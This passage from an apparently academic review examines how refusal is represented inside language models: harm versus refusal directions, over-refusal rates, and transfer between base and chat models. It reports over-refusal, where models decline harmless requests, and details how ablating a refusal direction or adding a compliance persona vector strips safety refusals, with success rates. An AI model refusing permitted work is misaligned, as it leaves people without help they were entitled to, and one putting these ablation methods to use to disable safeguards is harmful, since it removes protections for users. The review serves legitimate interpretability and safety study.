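Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for topic with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. If the person is invented, the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, and if the person is a real private individual, it should refuse to protect their privacy. Each of these two prompts has a matching control that the model should answer. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with versions of each they had trained further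 on both kinds of refusal.

For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is considerably higher than most of the similarities Joad and colleagues report between safety and non-safety categories in Gemma, perhaps because the prompts match in topic. The matching could also inflate the similarity, because a question about an invented person's phone number still looks like a request for private data, and the model may be refusing it partly for safety.

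A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 81% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on what the two kinds of refusal share. The ignorance classifier may instead have learned to spot invented names, which would help little with safety refusals.

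They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers supply the reason. Their evidence is that the part specific to ignorance stays close to zero through most of the network and appears only in the last layers. But activation vectors generally grow longer in later layers, which would exaggerate a late difference. The classifiers also transferred unequally from the early layers onwards, so some of the distinction must be present well before the last layers.

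### Over-refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, to perform on alarming text. In the middle layers, the activations grouped by task, and a wrongly refused translation request lay close to the translation requests that the model had answered. They argue that wrongly refused requests don't simply lie too far along one refusal direction, as they should if refusal had a single direction.

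The direction from answered requests to wrongly refused ones differed between tasks. Removing the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals (from 65% to 20%) more than over-refusals (from 55% to 25%). A correction tailored to each task eliminated over-refusals and left correct refusals at 30%.

The evidence is much weaker outside Llama. The researchers calculated how much of each set of task directions a single best direction could capture:

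| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

For Qwen and Gemma, one direction describes over-refusal almost as well as it does correct refusal. Even in Llama, all 48 over-refusals in the original analysis came from two tasks, though the pattern also appeared in a larger set of twelve tasks.

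Joad and colleagues estimated over-refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B from two different collections of requests and found a similarity of only about 0.15 between them. This supports the idea that over-refusal has no common direction, although one of the collections contained only 23 wrongly refused requests.

### The same direction in other languages

The direction appears to be more stable across languages than across reasons for refusing. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction transfers between languages in safety-trained models, according to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026). But models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data. Ifebi and colleagues find that in these languages, a model can often represent a request as harmful without activating the refusal direction strongly enough to refuse.

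### One control, several mechanisms

The 2024 result can hold even if a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever its total score exceeds 5, and three independent mechanisms contribute 4, 2 and 2 on a harmful request. The total is 8, so the model refuses. Removing the largest contribution lowers the total to 4 and stops the refusal, although the other two mechanisms still work. Removing one of the smaller contributions leaves 6, so the model still refuses, but removing both leaves 4 and stops the refusal. On a harmless request with a total of 0, adding 6 through any of the three mechanisms causes a refusal.

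An experimenter who found only the largest contribution would see it pass both of the 2024 tests. The calculation also fits Gemma 2 2B, where the difference-in-means vector is effective alone and the independent directions match its effect only when combined. It would not fit a model with backup directions that can each produce a refusal alone, because ablating one direction would leave the refusal in place. Such a backup may explain why Llama-2 resists ablation when it has its default system prompt.

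The 2024 claim still holds for controlling refusals of plainly harmful requests, but not if it means that every refusal depends on one direction. This matters when comparing small and large models, because if each model contains a cone of working directions, the search may select a different part of the cone in each model.

The part shared across many reasons for refusing may be little more than preparation for an apologetic opening, as the recipe explanation would predict, so it does not clearly favour the persistence explanation either. Son and colleagues found that their common direction makes "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. Joad and colleagues took their feature measurements at the token just before the reply begins, where such preparation would appear.

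## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues left open what the refusal direction represents. It could represent the harmfulness of the request or the model's decision to refuse. Their difference-in-means does not separate the two, because the models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones.

Suppose that harmful content adds a vector a to some average activation m, and that an upcoming refusal adds a vector b. There are then four kinds of request, with these averages:

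| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | m + a + b | m + a |
| Harmless request | m + b | m |

The standard method subtracts a model's activations on harmless requests it answers from its activations on harmful requests it refuses. The result combines recognising harm with deciding to refuse. To isolate the decision to refuse, researchers can subtract activations on answered harmful requests from those on refused harmful requests. To isolate the recognition of harm, they can subtract activations on answered harmless requests from those on answered harmful requests. Both comparisons need harmful requests that the model wrongly answers, and a well-trained model answers few of them. The two components also may not simply add together in real activations.

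Ablation and addition can't separate a from b, because they remove or add both at once.

### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked at the requests that models get wrong. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the prompt, which is the last of the fixed tokens the chat format adds after the request.

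The fixed tokens seem to matter for refusal. When the researchers deleted them, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. But deleting them also takes a model out of the format it was trained on, which could weaken refusals by itself.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed the average activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average the misjudged requests resembled more. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused mostly resembled the harmless average. At the end of the prompt, this pattern reversed (in Llama-2, only in the later layers). Many of the wrongly refused requests contain alarming words. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain the easiest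 way to sever one's employment with a company. Such requests still resembled harmless ones at the end of the request, which suggests that the activations there reflect more than vocabulary.

At each position, the researchers then took the difference between the averages for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. This gave a "harmfulness direction" from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Harmfulness and refusal are still confounded in both comparisons, so the argument for separating the two directions depends on their coming from different positions.

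The harmfulness and refusal directions are different vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, activations on refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and activations on answered requests averaged −0.14. Yet adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

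### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues told the directions apart using a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite words. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that classifies the request as harmful should therefore begin with "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply.

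Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request and that the refusal direction mainly carries a surface signal to refuse.

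However, the experiment varied the place as well as the direction. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token in the prompt, because adding it to the request tokens alone had almost no effect. If a vector pushes the model towards the word "No" just before the reply, that push could hide any effect the vector also has on the judgement. The researchers also had to adapt the question to each model, since these small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

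Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to repeat the result in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed success. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1 8B it first reversed 23%. When the test was rerun with the vector's length matched to a random control, it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore reasonably good in Qwen models and uncertain in Llama.

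### Comparisons that hold one factor fixed

A better choice of requests can reduce the confound directly. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal direction for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by subtracting activations on harmful requests that the model answered from activations on those it refused. This contrast is meant to remove features of harmful content, which would leave b in the notation above. Some of a probably survives, because models tend to refuse blatant requests and answer borderline ones, so the refused requests are likely to be more harmful on average.

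Siu and colleagues made the opposite comparison, holding refusal fixed. They subtracted representations of refused harmless requests from those of refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues cite Siu and colleagues' finding that the resulting direction may not induce refusal effectively, which would be expected if the content represented at the end of the prompt doesn't drive refusal by itself.

Yet an experiment in an appendix by Zhao and colleagues suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests they had refused, then subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for these harmful ones. The model answers both sets, so the subtraction should leave only the vector a. Adding the result to the activations for harmless requests still produced refusals at a high rate. Perhaps the fine-tuned model still computes something like a refusal signal,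 but the signal no longer controls the reply. Or harmful content may itself induce refusal at this position. The two-vector picture doesn't allow for the first possibility, because it makes no distinction between a refusal signal and an actual refusal.

It is also unclear how well any one direction captures the decision to refuse. AUC measures how often a score ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, with 0.5 as chance. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Alex Kwon, 2026) found no single direction in Qwen models that distinguished refusal from compliance with an AUC above about 0.73, whereas a linear classifier on the full activation vector reached about 0.85. A linear classifier also projects activations onto a single fitted direction, so the gap may reflect how researchers find directions more than how many are needed to capture the decision.

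Wording can also affect refusal through the direction. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that appending text to a request made eight models refuse more often. Subtracting each model's refusal direction undid between 41% and 92% of the increase, while subtracting random directions of the same length had almost no effect. These results are compatible with the direction representing harm, the coming response or an intermediate step.

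### Which information refusal depends on

The distinction between harm and refusal would be less important if refusal and moral judgement both started from the same broad understanding of a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether they do, using pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling them honestly. The method replaces part of the activations for one request with the corresponding part from the other, then measures how much the model's refusal signal and moral judgement change. The replaced part can be a whole subspace of moral features or a single harm direction.

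Refusal seems to depend on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 7B and on much broader moral content in Llama-3.1 8B. In OLMo, replacing the largest moral subspace tested (16 dimensions) reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the extra moral content added nothing. In Llama, a moral subspace reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal.

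Ablation gave a matching result. Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo's accuracy on moral judgements but lowered Llama's from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions left Llama's accuracy at 75%. At least in Llama, then, the refusal direction does more than make the model apologize; it also affects moral judgements.

The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests on a scale of graded intent, so there was little refusal to explain. The comparison between families is suggestive, but the models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in refusal training.

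### Persona and the last step before a refusal

A model might recognise harm and start to refuse, yet still not write a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that the persona a model adopts can intervene at this last step. They prompted Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to behave compliantly or uncompliantly, and subtracted the average activations to get a compliant-persona direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests, and combined it with further changes:

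| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

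Strengthening the refusal direction late restored refusals partly in Llama and fully in Qwen, but strengthening it early did not. Zhong and Li infer that the persona blocks the expression of refusal after the model has computed it. The random control shows that refusals return because of the particular direction removed, rather than because layer 22 was disturbed.

Llama almost never refused under the persona intervention, but this is partly misleading because only 42% of its replies complied, while 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. The evidence about layers is also weaker than it looks. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, but the researchers had just added the direction at that layer, so the removal cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 18 did nothing, as expected, because layer 18 comes before the addition. Removing it at layer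 22 is a more informative test because that layer comes after the addition.

Zhong and Li also argue that the persona vector doesn't merely subtract the refusal direction, because the cosine similarity between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long vector at that angle can still remove much of the component along the refusal direction. The experiment shows that a strong artificial push towards compliance can stop refusals, but not how much an ordinary persona affects them.

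### What might persist as models grow

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, models could keep a concept of harm as they grow while its link to refusal depends on post-training, as in the mixed explanation. A working refusal direction in a larger model would then show that its developers had linked the concept to refusal, but a model without one could still have the concept.

Some evidence supports this mixed explanation. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of answered harmful requests, the models began to answer other harmful requests too, but the measure of harmfulness at the end of the request hardly changed. This was little training, however, and the refusal direction also largely survived it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation across languages in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its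 parameters for each token. The model detects harm in its middle layers in all the languages tested but refuses unevenly, much as Ifebi and colleagues observed in languages with little training data. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10.

Training can also be designed to strengthen the connection. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a penalty whenever a harmful request failed to activate both the harmfulness and the refusal directions. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers. In Llama, refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised them to 23.9%. The new method also penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless requests,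 which may account for part of the improvement.

Other results from Chua and colleagues are evidence against a clean separation between harmfulness and refusal. In Llama-3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers, especially around layer 12, and diverge only in the late layers. In the closely related Llama-3 8B, the two directions induced refusal most effectively at layers 9 and 11, near the depth where they may be nearly the same. One signal that later splits into a representation of harm and a plan to refuse would fit these measurements better than two signals that are separate throughout.

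The activations at the end of the prompt contain information about harm as well as the decision to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers could use these activations to distinguish ten categories of harm, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97. Later layers may not use this information, but its presence shows that harm and refusal are not strictly separated by position.

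The concept of harm may be less unified than the mixed explanation suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of every such request, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed 32% of those judgements. The categories were more distinct in Qwen2 and Llama-3 than in the older Llama-2, although all three models are about the same size.

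This variety limits how well one harm direction works on new data. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from Qwen2's harmfulness representation caught only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts in an unfamiliar dataset, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from each category to the reference set raised this to between 83% and 95%, so the information was present but not captured by the original average. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that a detector based on similarity to harmful examples missed many harmful requests from other datasets, while one based on the refusal direction was more stable. These results fit poorly with the idea that the representation of harm is stable while refusal varies, at least when researchers summarise harm as a single average.

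There is still little evidence from large models. Zhao and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and say their findings may not generalise to larger ones. Chua and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 8B with Llama-3.1 70B, using a score that is high where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ from each other but each stays similar between the prompt and the reply. The two models had nearly the same scores at each relative depth. The separation therefore seems to persist in a model about nine times larger, but both models belong to the same family, so similar training recipes could also explain the match.

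## What base models already contain before refusal training

If models represent harm and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues argue, they could learn to represent harm in pretraining and refusal only in post-training. Researchers test this by comparing a chat model with the base model its developers started from.

Comparing a base model with its chat version is easier than comparing two unrelated models. Post-training starts from the base model's parameters and usually changes them fairly little, so both versions have the same number of layers, the same width and roughly the same coordinates. A researcher can take a vector from one and use it in the other without converting it.

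### The chat model's direction in the base model

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of four models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through both versions and measured the cosine similarity between each activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. On this evidence, they suggest that safety fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation.

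The result shows that base models separate the two kinds of instruction along this direction. The direction came from the chat model's activations, so it wasn't guaranteed to separate them in the base model. But the researchers only measured the base models' activations and didn't ablate or add the direction, so the experiment can't show that it causes refusal in a base model.

A base model could give this result without any refusal mechanism. Suppose, as before, that the chat model's direction is the sum of a vector a = (3, 0) for harmful content and a vector b = (0, 4) for an upcoming refusal, which gives (3, 4). If the base model represents harm in the same way but has no refusal signal, its harmful and harmless averages differ by (3, 0). The cosine similarity between (3, 0) and (3, 4) is 0.6, so harmful instructions would line up with the "refusal direction" purely because of a.

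### Recognising harm without refusing

Base models also distinguished harmful from harmless text in other experiments. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) trained simple classifiers on hidden states at the last token. From the early layers onwards, the classifiers separated malicious from normal inputs with nearly 100% accuracy, and the paper argues that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. On the embedding layer, the classifiers did little better than chance. That doesn't rule out that they relied on alarming words in later layers, because the embedding at the last position contains only the last token, and attention starts to bring in the other words in the first layer.

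*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) covers larger models, up to Llama-3.1 70B. In all seven base models it examines, the activations separate text by each of five moral categories, though the threshold for separation was low (an AUC above 0.55). Post-training changed this structure in ways that varied by model family.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harm recognition and refusal in the same models, which makes their evidence more useful here. They compared 18 base models with their chat versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they trained a classifier on the updates that each attention and MLP part adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into word predictions before and after each update, as if the model had to reply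 at that point, and computed a score:

E = ln(Σ e^z over refusal words) − ln(Σ e^z over compliance words)

Here z is the model's raw score for a word, so E is higher when refusal words are more likely relative to compliance words. The change in E across an update measures how far that update pushes the model towards refusing. Weng and colleagues averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, to remove any push that is equally strong for both and so unrelated to harm.

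Post-training did not systematically improve the classifiers' ability to recognise harm, but the MLPs' total push towards refusal on harmful prompts increased in all 18 pairs. The ratio of the MLPs' push towards refusal words to their push towards matched control words rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 in chat models. A ratio of 1 means no preference for refusal words.

The mixed explanation predicts this result. However, the measurements may underestimate refusal in base models. Weng and colleagues measured chat models just before the reply, in the chat format, but measured base models at the final token of the input. Without a cue that an assistant is about to speak, a base model might continue the request. In six pairs, the researchers gave both versions the same input and measured at the same position, and the MLPs' push towards refusal was still stronger in the chat models. The increase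 therefore seems real, even if its size depends on the format.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse requests when prompted to reply as an assistant. Arditi and colleagues had described refusal as developing only during fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, challenges this with results from three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). The researchers presented each request as a user's message and had the model write the assistant's reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase.

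On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. If the base models were merely bad at following instructions, they would probably have failed on more of the harmless requests too.

Kissane and colleagues then computed refusal directions from both the base and the chat version of each model, using 32 pairs of requests, and tested both directions in the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and made the models refuse harmless requests too. Ablating either one nearly eliminated refusals. These base models therefore pass the two tests that Arditi and colleagues applied to chat models, which is why Kissane and colleagues think fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

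LLaMA 1 was different. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and adding a refusal direction made it refuse more, but ablating one made little difference. In Vicuna 7B, its chat version, ablating the chat model's direction worked, but ablating the base model's did not. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. When the researchers added the base direction to the base model, it often claimed that it did not understand the request or could not do it, which they call an "incompetent refusal".

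A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused only 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began with an introduction describing a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. The comment gives no rate for harmless requests, so the introduction may have made Pythia refuse almost any request.

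A base model predicts what the speaker in a document would say next, and different speakers refuse different things. One commenter points out that the model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, the base model has learned that some speakers decline harmful requests, and post-training makes it write as one of those speakers by default. A single refusal rate for a base model therefore isn't very informative.

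### Refusals in pretraining text

Base models could have learned to refuse from several kinds of text, most obviously ChatGPT's replies. Those replies can't explain LLaMA 1's refusals, though, because its developers collected all of their web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Base models may also learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. Kissane's co-author Arthur Conmy suggests that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online. This would explain why LLaMA 1's refusals so often state that it doesn't know how to help. It would also mean that some refusals by base models have little to do with harm, except that people are more likely to say they can't help with harmful requests.

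Developers may also have included chat data in pretraining. According to the Qwen2 technical report, which commenters on the post quote, that model's pretraining data includes instruction-following tasks and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the same was true of its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, but that model's behaviour suggests that it might be. The Qwen base model had no trouble with the Qwen chat format, whereas the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the Gemma format, until the researchers modified it. The developers of Gemma 2 also filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. This could make a refusal a more likely continuation of a harmful request, since the filter removes many of the documents in which someone complies.

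Some researchers deliberately put refusals into pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by taking web pages that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful and rewriting them as conversations in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular safety reflections to pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful completions succeeded 9.89% of the time with its baseline model, 2.92% with the reflections, and 1.01% with a variant of the method. These results show that pretraining alone can teach some safety behaviour, though not necessarily refusal, since a model can also fail to produce harmful text by changing the subject.

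If Qwen's base model learned to refuse from chat transcripts, its refusal direction also comes from the training recipe. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are better evidence of what human writing alone can teach, but neither family includes a base model in which ablating a single direction stops refusals.

### Moving directions forward and back

When Kissane and colleagues use a chat model's direction in its base model, they are doing a backward transfer, which tests whether the base model can already respond to that direction. A forward transfer uses the base model's direction in the chat model to test whether the chat model still relies on what the base model had, and either transfer can work without the other.

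Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, focused on forward transfer. Closely following the method of Arditi and colleagues, they computed refusal directions for three versions of Llama-3.1 8B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished chat model, which they call the instruct model. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two.

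They then tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, again counting stock refusal openings:

| Model | Direction used | Refusals of harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Supervised | None | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised | Supervised | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised | Base | 99% | 85% |
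| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Supervised | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affected the instruct model. Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a direction for whether a statement is true, and on all six of their datasets the base model's direction steered the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own did. This suggests that post-training mostly preserved the truthfulness direction but not the refusal direction.

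The low similarity between the refusal directions is weaker evidence than the failed transfer. All three selected vectors came from layer 11, but the base model's came from the fourth token from the end of the prompt and the instruct model's came from the last token. In the base model's format, only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon follow the request, so the fourth token from the end is probably the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues found that vectors from the end of the request and the end of the prompt differ greatly even within one model. If the comparison used the selected vectors, some of the difference may come from token position rather than post-training.

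The base model's lower refusal rate can't account for the difference on its own. Suppose that both versions used the same a and b, at right angles to each other. The instruct model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so its direction is about a + b. The base model refuses 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so b would appear in its direction at only a fifth of the strength:

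r_base = a + 0.2b

r_instruct ≈ a + b

The cosine similarity between these two vectors can't fall below about 0.75, whatever the lengths of a and b. A very low similarity means that at least one underlying vector has changed, or that the researchers measured them in different places.

The base direction also explains refusal poorly in the base model itself. Adding it made the model refuse 59% of harmless requests, but ablating it lowered refusals of harmful ones only from 21% to 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests. Kissane and colleagues likewise found that addition worked in LLaMA 1 but ablation did not. Llama-3.1 came out well after ChatGPT, so whether a model's training data predates ChatGPT can't by itself explain why the Llama models differ from the other two.

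The base direction did make the supervised model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is so prone to refuse that almost any push towards refusal is enough, and that later preference optimisation may have reduced this tendency in the instruct model. But the supervised model is Llama-3.1 8B fine-tuned on the public Tulu 3 dataset, and Meta trained the instruct model separately, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

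Ablating the supervised model's direction in the instruct model cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, although the two models had different post-training. Perhaps the base model already determines where a refusal mechanism will develop, or the two sets of refusal data were similar enough to produce similar directions. Strangely, the same direction was less effective in the supervised model it came from, where 79% of refusals remained after ablation.

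### What post-training adds

Du and colleagues repeated the forward test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had found working base directions. They conclude that forward transfer fails in both. Their figures for Qwen suggest something more mixed:

| Chat model | Direction used | Refusals of harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
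|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | None | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | 4% | 68% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 13% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 0% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Base | 87% | 9% |

In Qwen, ablating the base direction removed most refusals, nearly as many as ablating the chat direction. The base direction was clearly weaker only when added. It may have been too short, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, whereas Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. Ablation doesn't depend on length, so it better tests whether the chat model still uses the base direction. By that test, forward transfer works in Qwen and largely fails in Gemma and Llama-3.1.

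Qwen's base model is also the one that most plausibly saw chat data in pretraining. If it had already learned to refuse the way its chat version does, post-training would have had less to change. Results from one small model can't establish this explanation, but it fits the results better than the idea that base models in general contain the finished refusal mechanism.

Gemma is harder to explain because the chat direction works in the base model but the base direction barely works in the chat model. Both results are possible if post-training adds to the existing mechanism without replacing it. The earlier vectors (3, 0) and (3, 4) can illustrate this if the first number now stands for whatever the base model uses to refuse and the second for what post-training adds. The chat direction, (3, 4), includes the older part, so adding it to the base model pushes that model towards refusal, and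 ablating it weakens the base model's own signal from 3 to 1.92. The base direction, (3, 0), contains none of the newer part, so ablating it in the chat model leaves (0, 4), which may be enough for a refusal.

Backward transfer is weak evidence that post-training left refusal unchanged. It does show that the base model already had some way of turning part of the chat direction into a refusal. This is a stronger claim than the one in Arditi and colleagues' appendix, where the base model might only have been recognising harm. Showing that the chat model still depends on the same mechanism also requires forward transfer, which so far has been substantial only in Qwen.

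The experiments support the mixed explanation best, though the link between harm and refusal in some base models is stronger than that explanation predicts. The evidence for a pretrained concept of harm is the most consistent and covers the widest range of model sizes. Base models also seem to learn a tendency to refuse during pretraining, but it varies with the prompt and, in recent models, may come from chat data. The measurements by Weng and colleagues and the failed forward transfers in Gemma and Llama-3.1 suggest that post-training still accounts for much of the connection between harm and refusal.

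All the experiments that moved a direction between a base model and its chat version used models with at most 9 billion parameters. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* shows that a 70-billion-parameter base model can represent moral categories, but not that it has a direction that controls refusal.

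## How the training recipe shapes the direction

Comparisons with base models suggest that post-training creates much of the link between harm and refusal. The 2024 study's findings are therefore more likely to hold for other chat models if developers trained its thirteen models to refuse in different ways.

### How the five families learned to refuse

Qwen's developers fine-tuned the models on the assistant's replies in example conversations they had prepared, some of which covered safety concerns such as violence, bias and pornography. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) also describes versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

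*Yi* (2024) reports that the model's developers used fewer than 10,000 dialogues and examined every one. They mixed these with safety data covering many risks, including self-harm, hate speech and privacy breaches, and added prompts that simulate attacks.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected only a few thousand example replies for safety training before switching entirely to RLHF. Meta trained a separate reward model for safety and used adversarial prompts, which try to provoke harmful replies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar approach for Llama-3 and adds a guideline on the tone of refusals that all new safety data had to follow. Meta also used adversarial prompts, along with harmless prompts that resemble them, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The Llama-3 paper came out after the 2024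 study, so some details may not apply to the models in that study.

For Gemma, Google DeepMind followed training recipes inspired by its larger Gemini models and fine-tuned for dialogue, helpfulness and safety, according to *Gemma* (2024).

Arditi and colleagues sort the families by type of post-training and list the phrases that usually open their refusals:

| Family | Models | Type of post-training | Usual openings |
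|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | Fine-tuning | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Yi | 2 | Fine-tuning | "I'm sorry" |
| Gemma | 2 | Preference optimisation | "I cannot" |
| Llama-2 | 3 | Preference optimisation | "I cannot" |
| Llama-3 | 2 | Preference optimisation | "I cannot" |

The refusal direction appears both in models classed as fine-tuned and in models classed as preference-optimised, so it isn't specific to one training algorithm. But the two categories overlap. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained on example replies before any preference optimisation, and Qwen is classed as fine-tuned even though its developers also used RLHF on some versions. The sample may not contain any model that learned to refuse from preferences alone.

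The opening words of refusals vary even less across models than the training algorithms do. All begin with "I" except Qwen's "As an AI". If the training recipe explains the refusal direction, this similarity matters more than the choice of algorithm, because the direction would come from training a model to respond to many different requests with the same first word.

Arditi and colleagues also kept a harmful request in their test and validation sets only if the model was more likely than not to begin its reply with a stock refusal phrase. This filter removes requests that the model would have answered, but also any that it would have refused in unusual words. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether unusually worded refusals depend on the same direction.

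### Why thirteen models are fewer than thirteen observations

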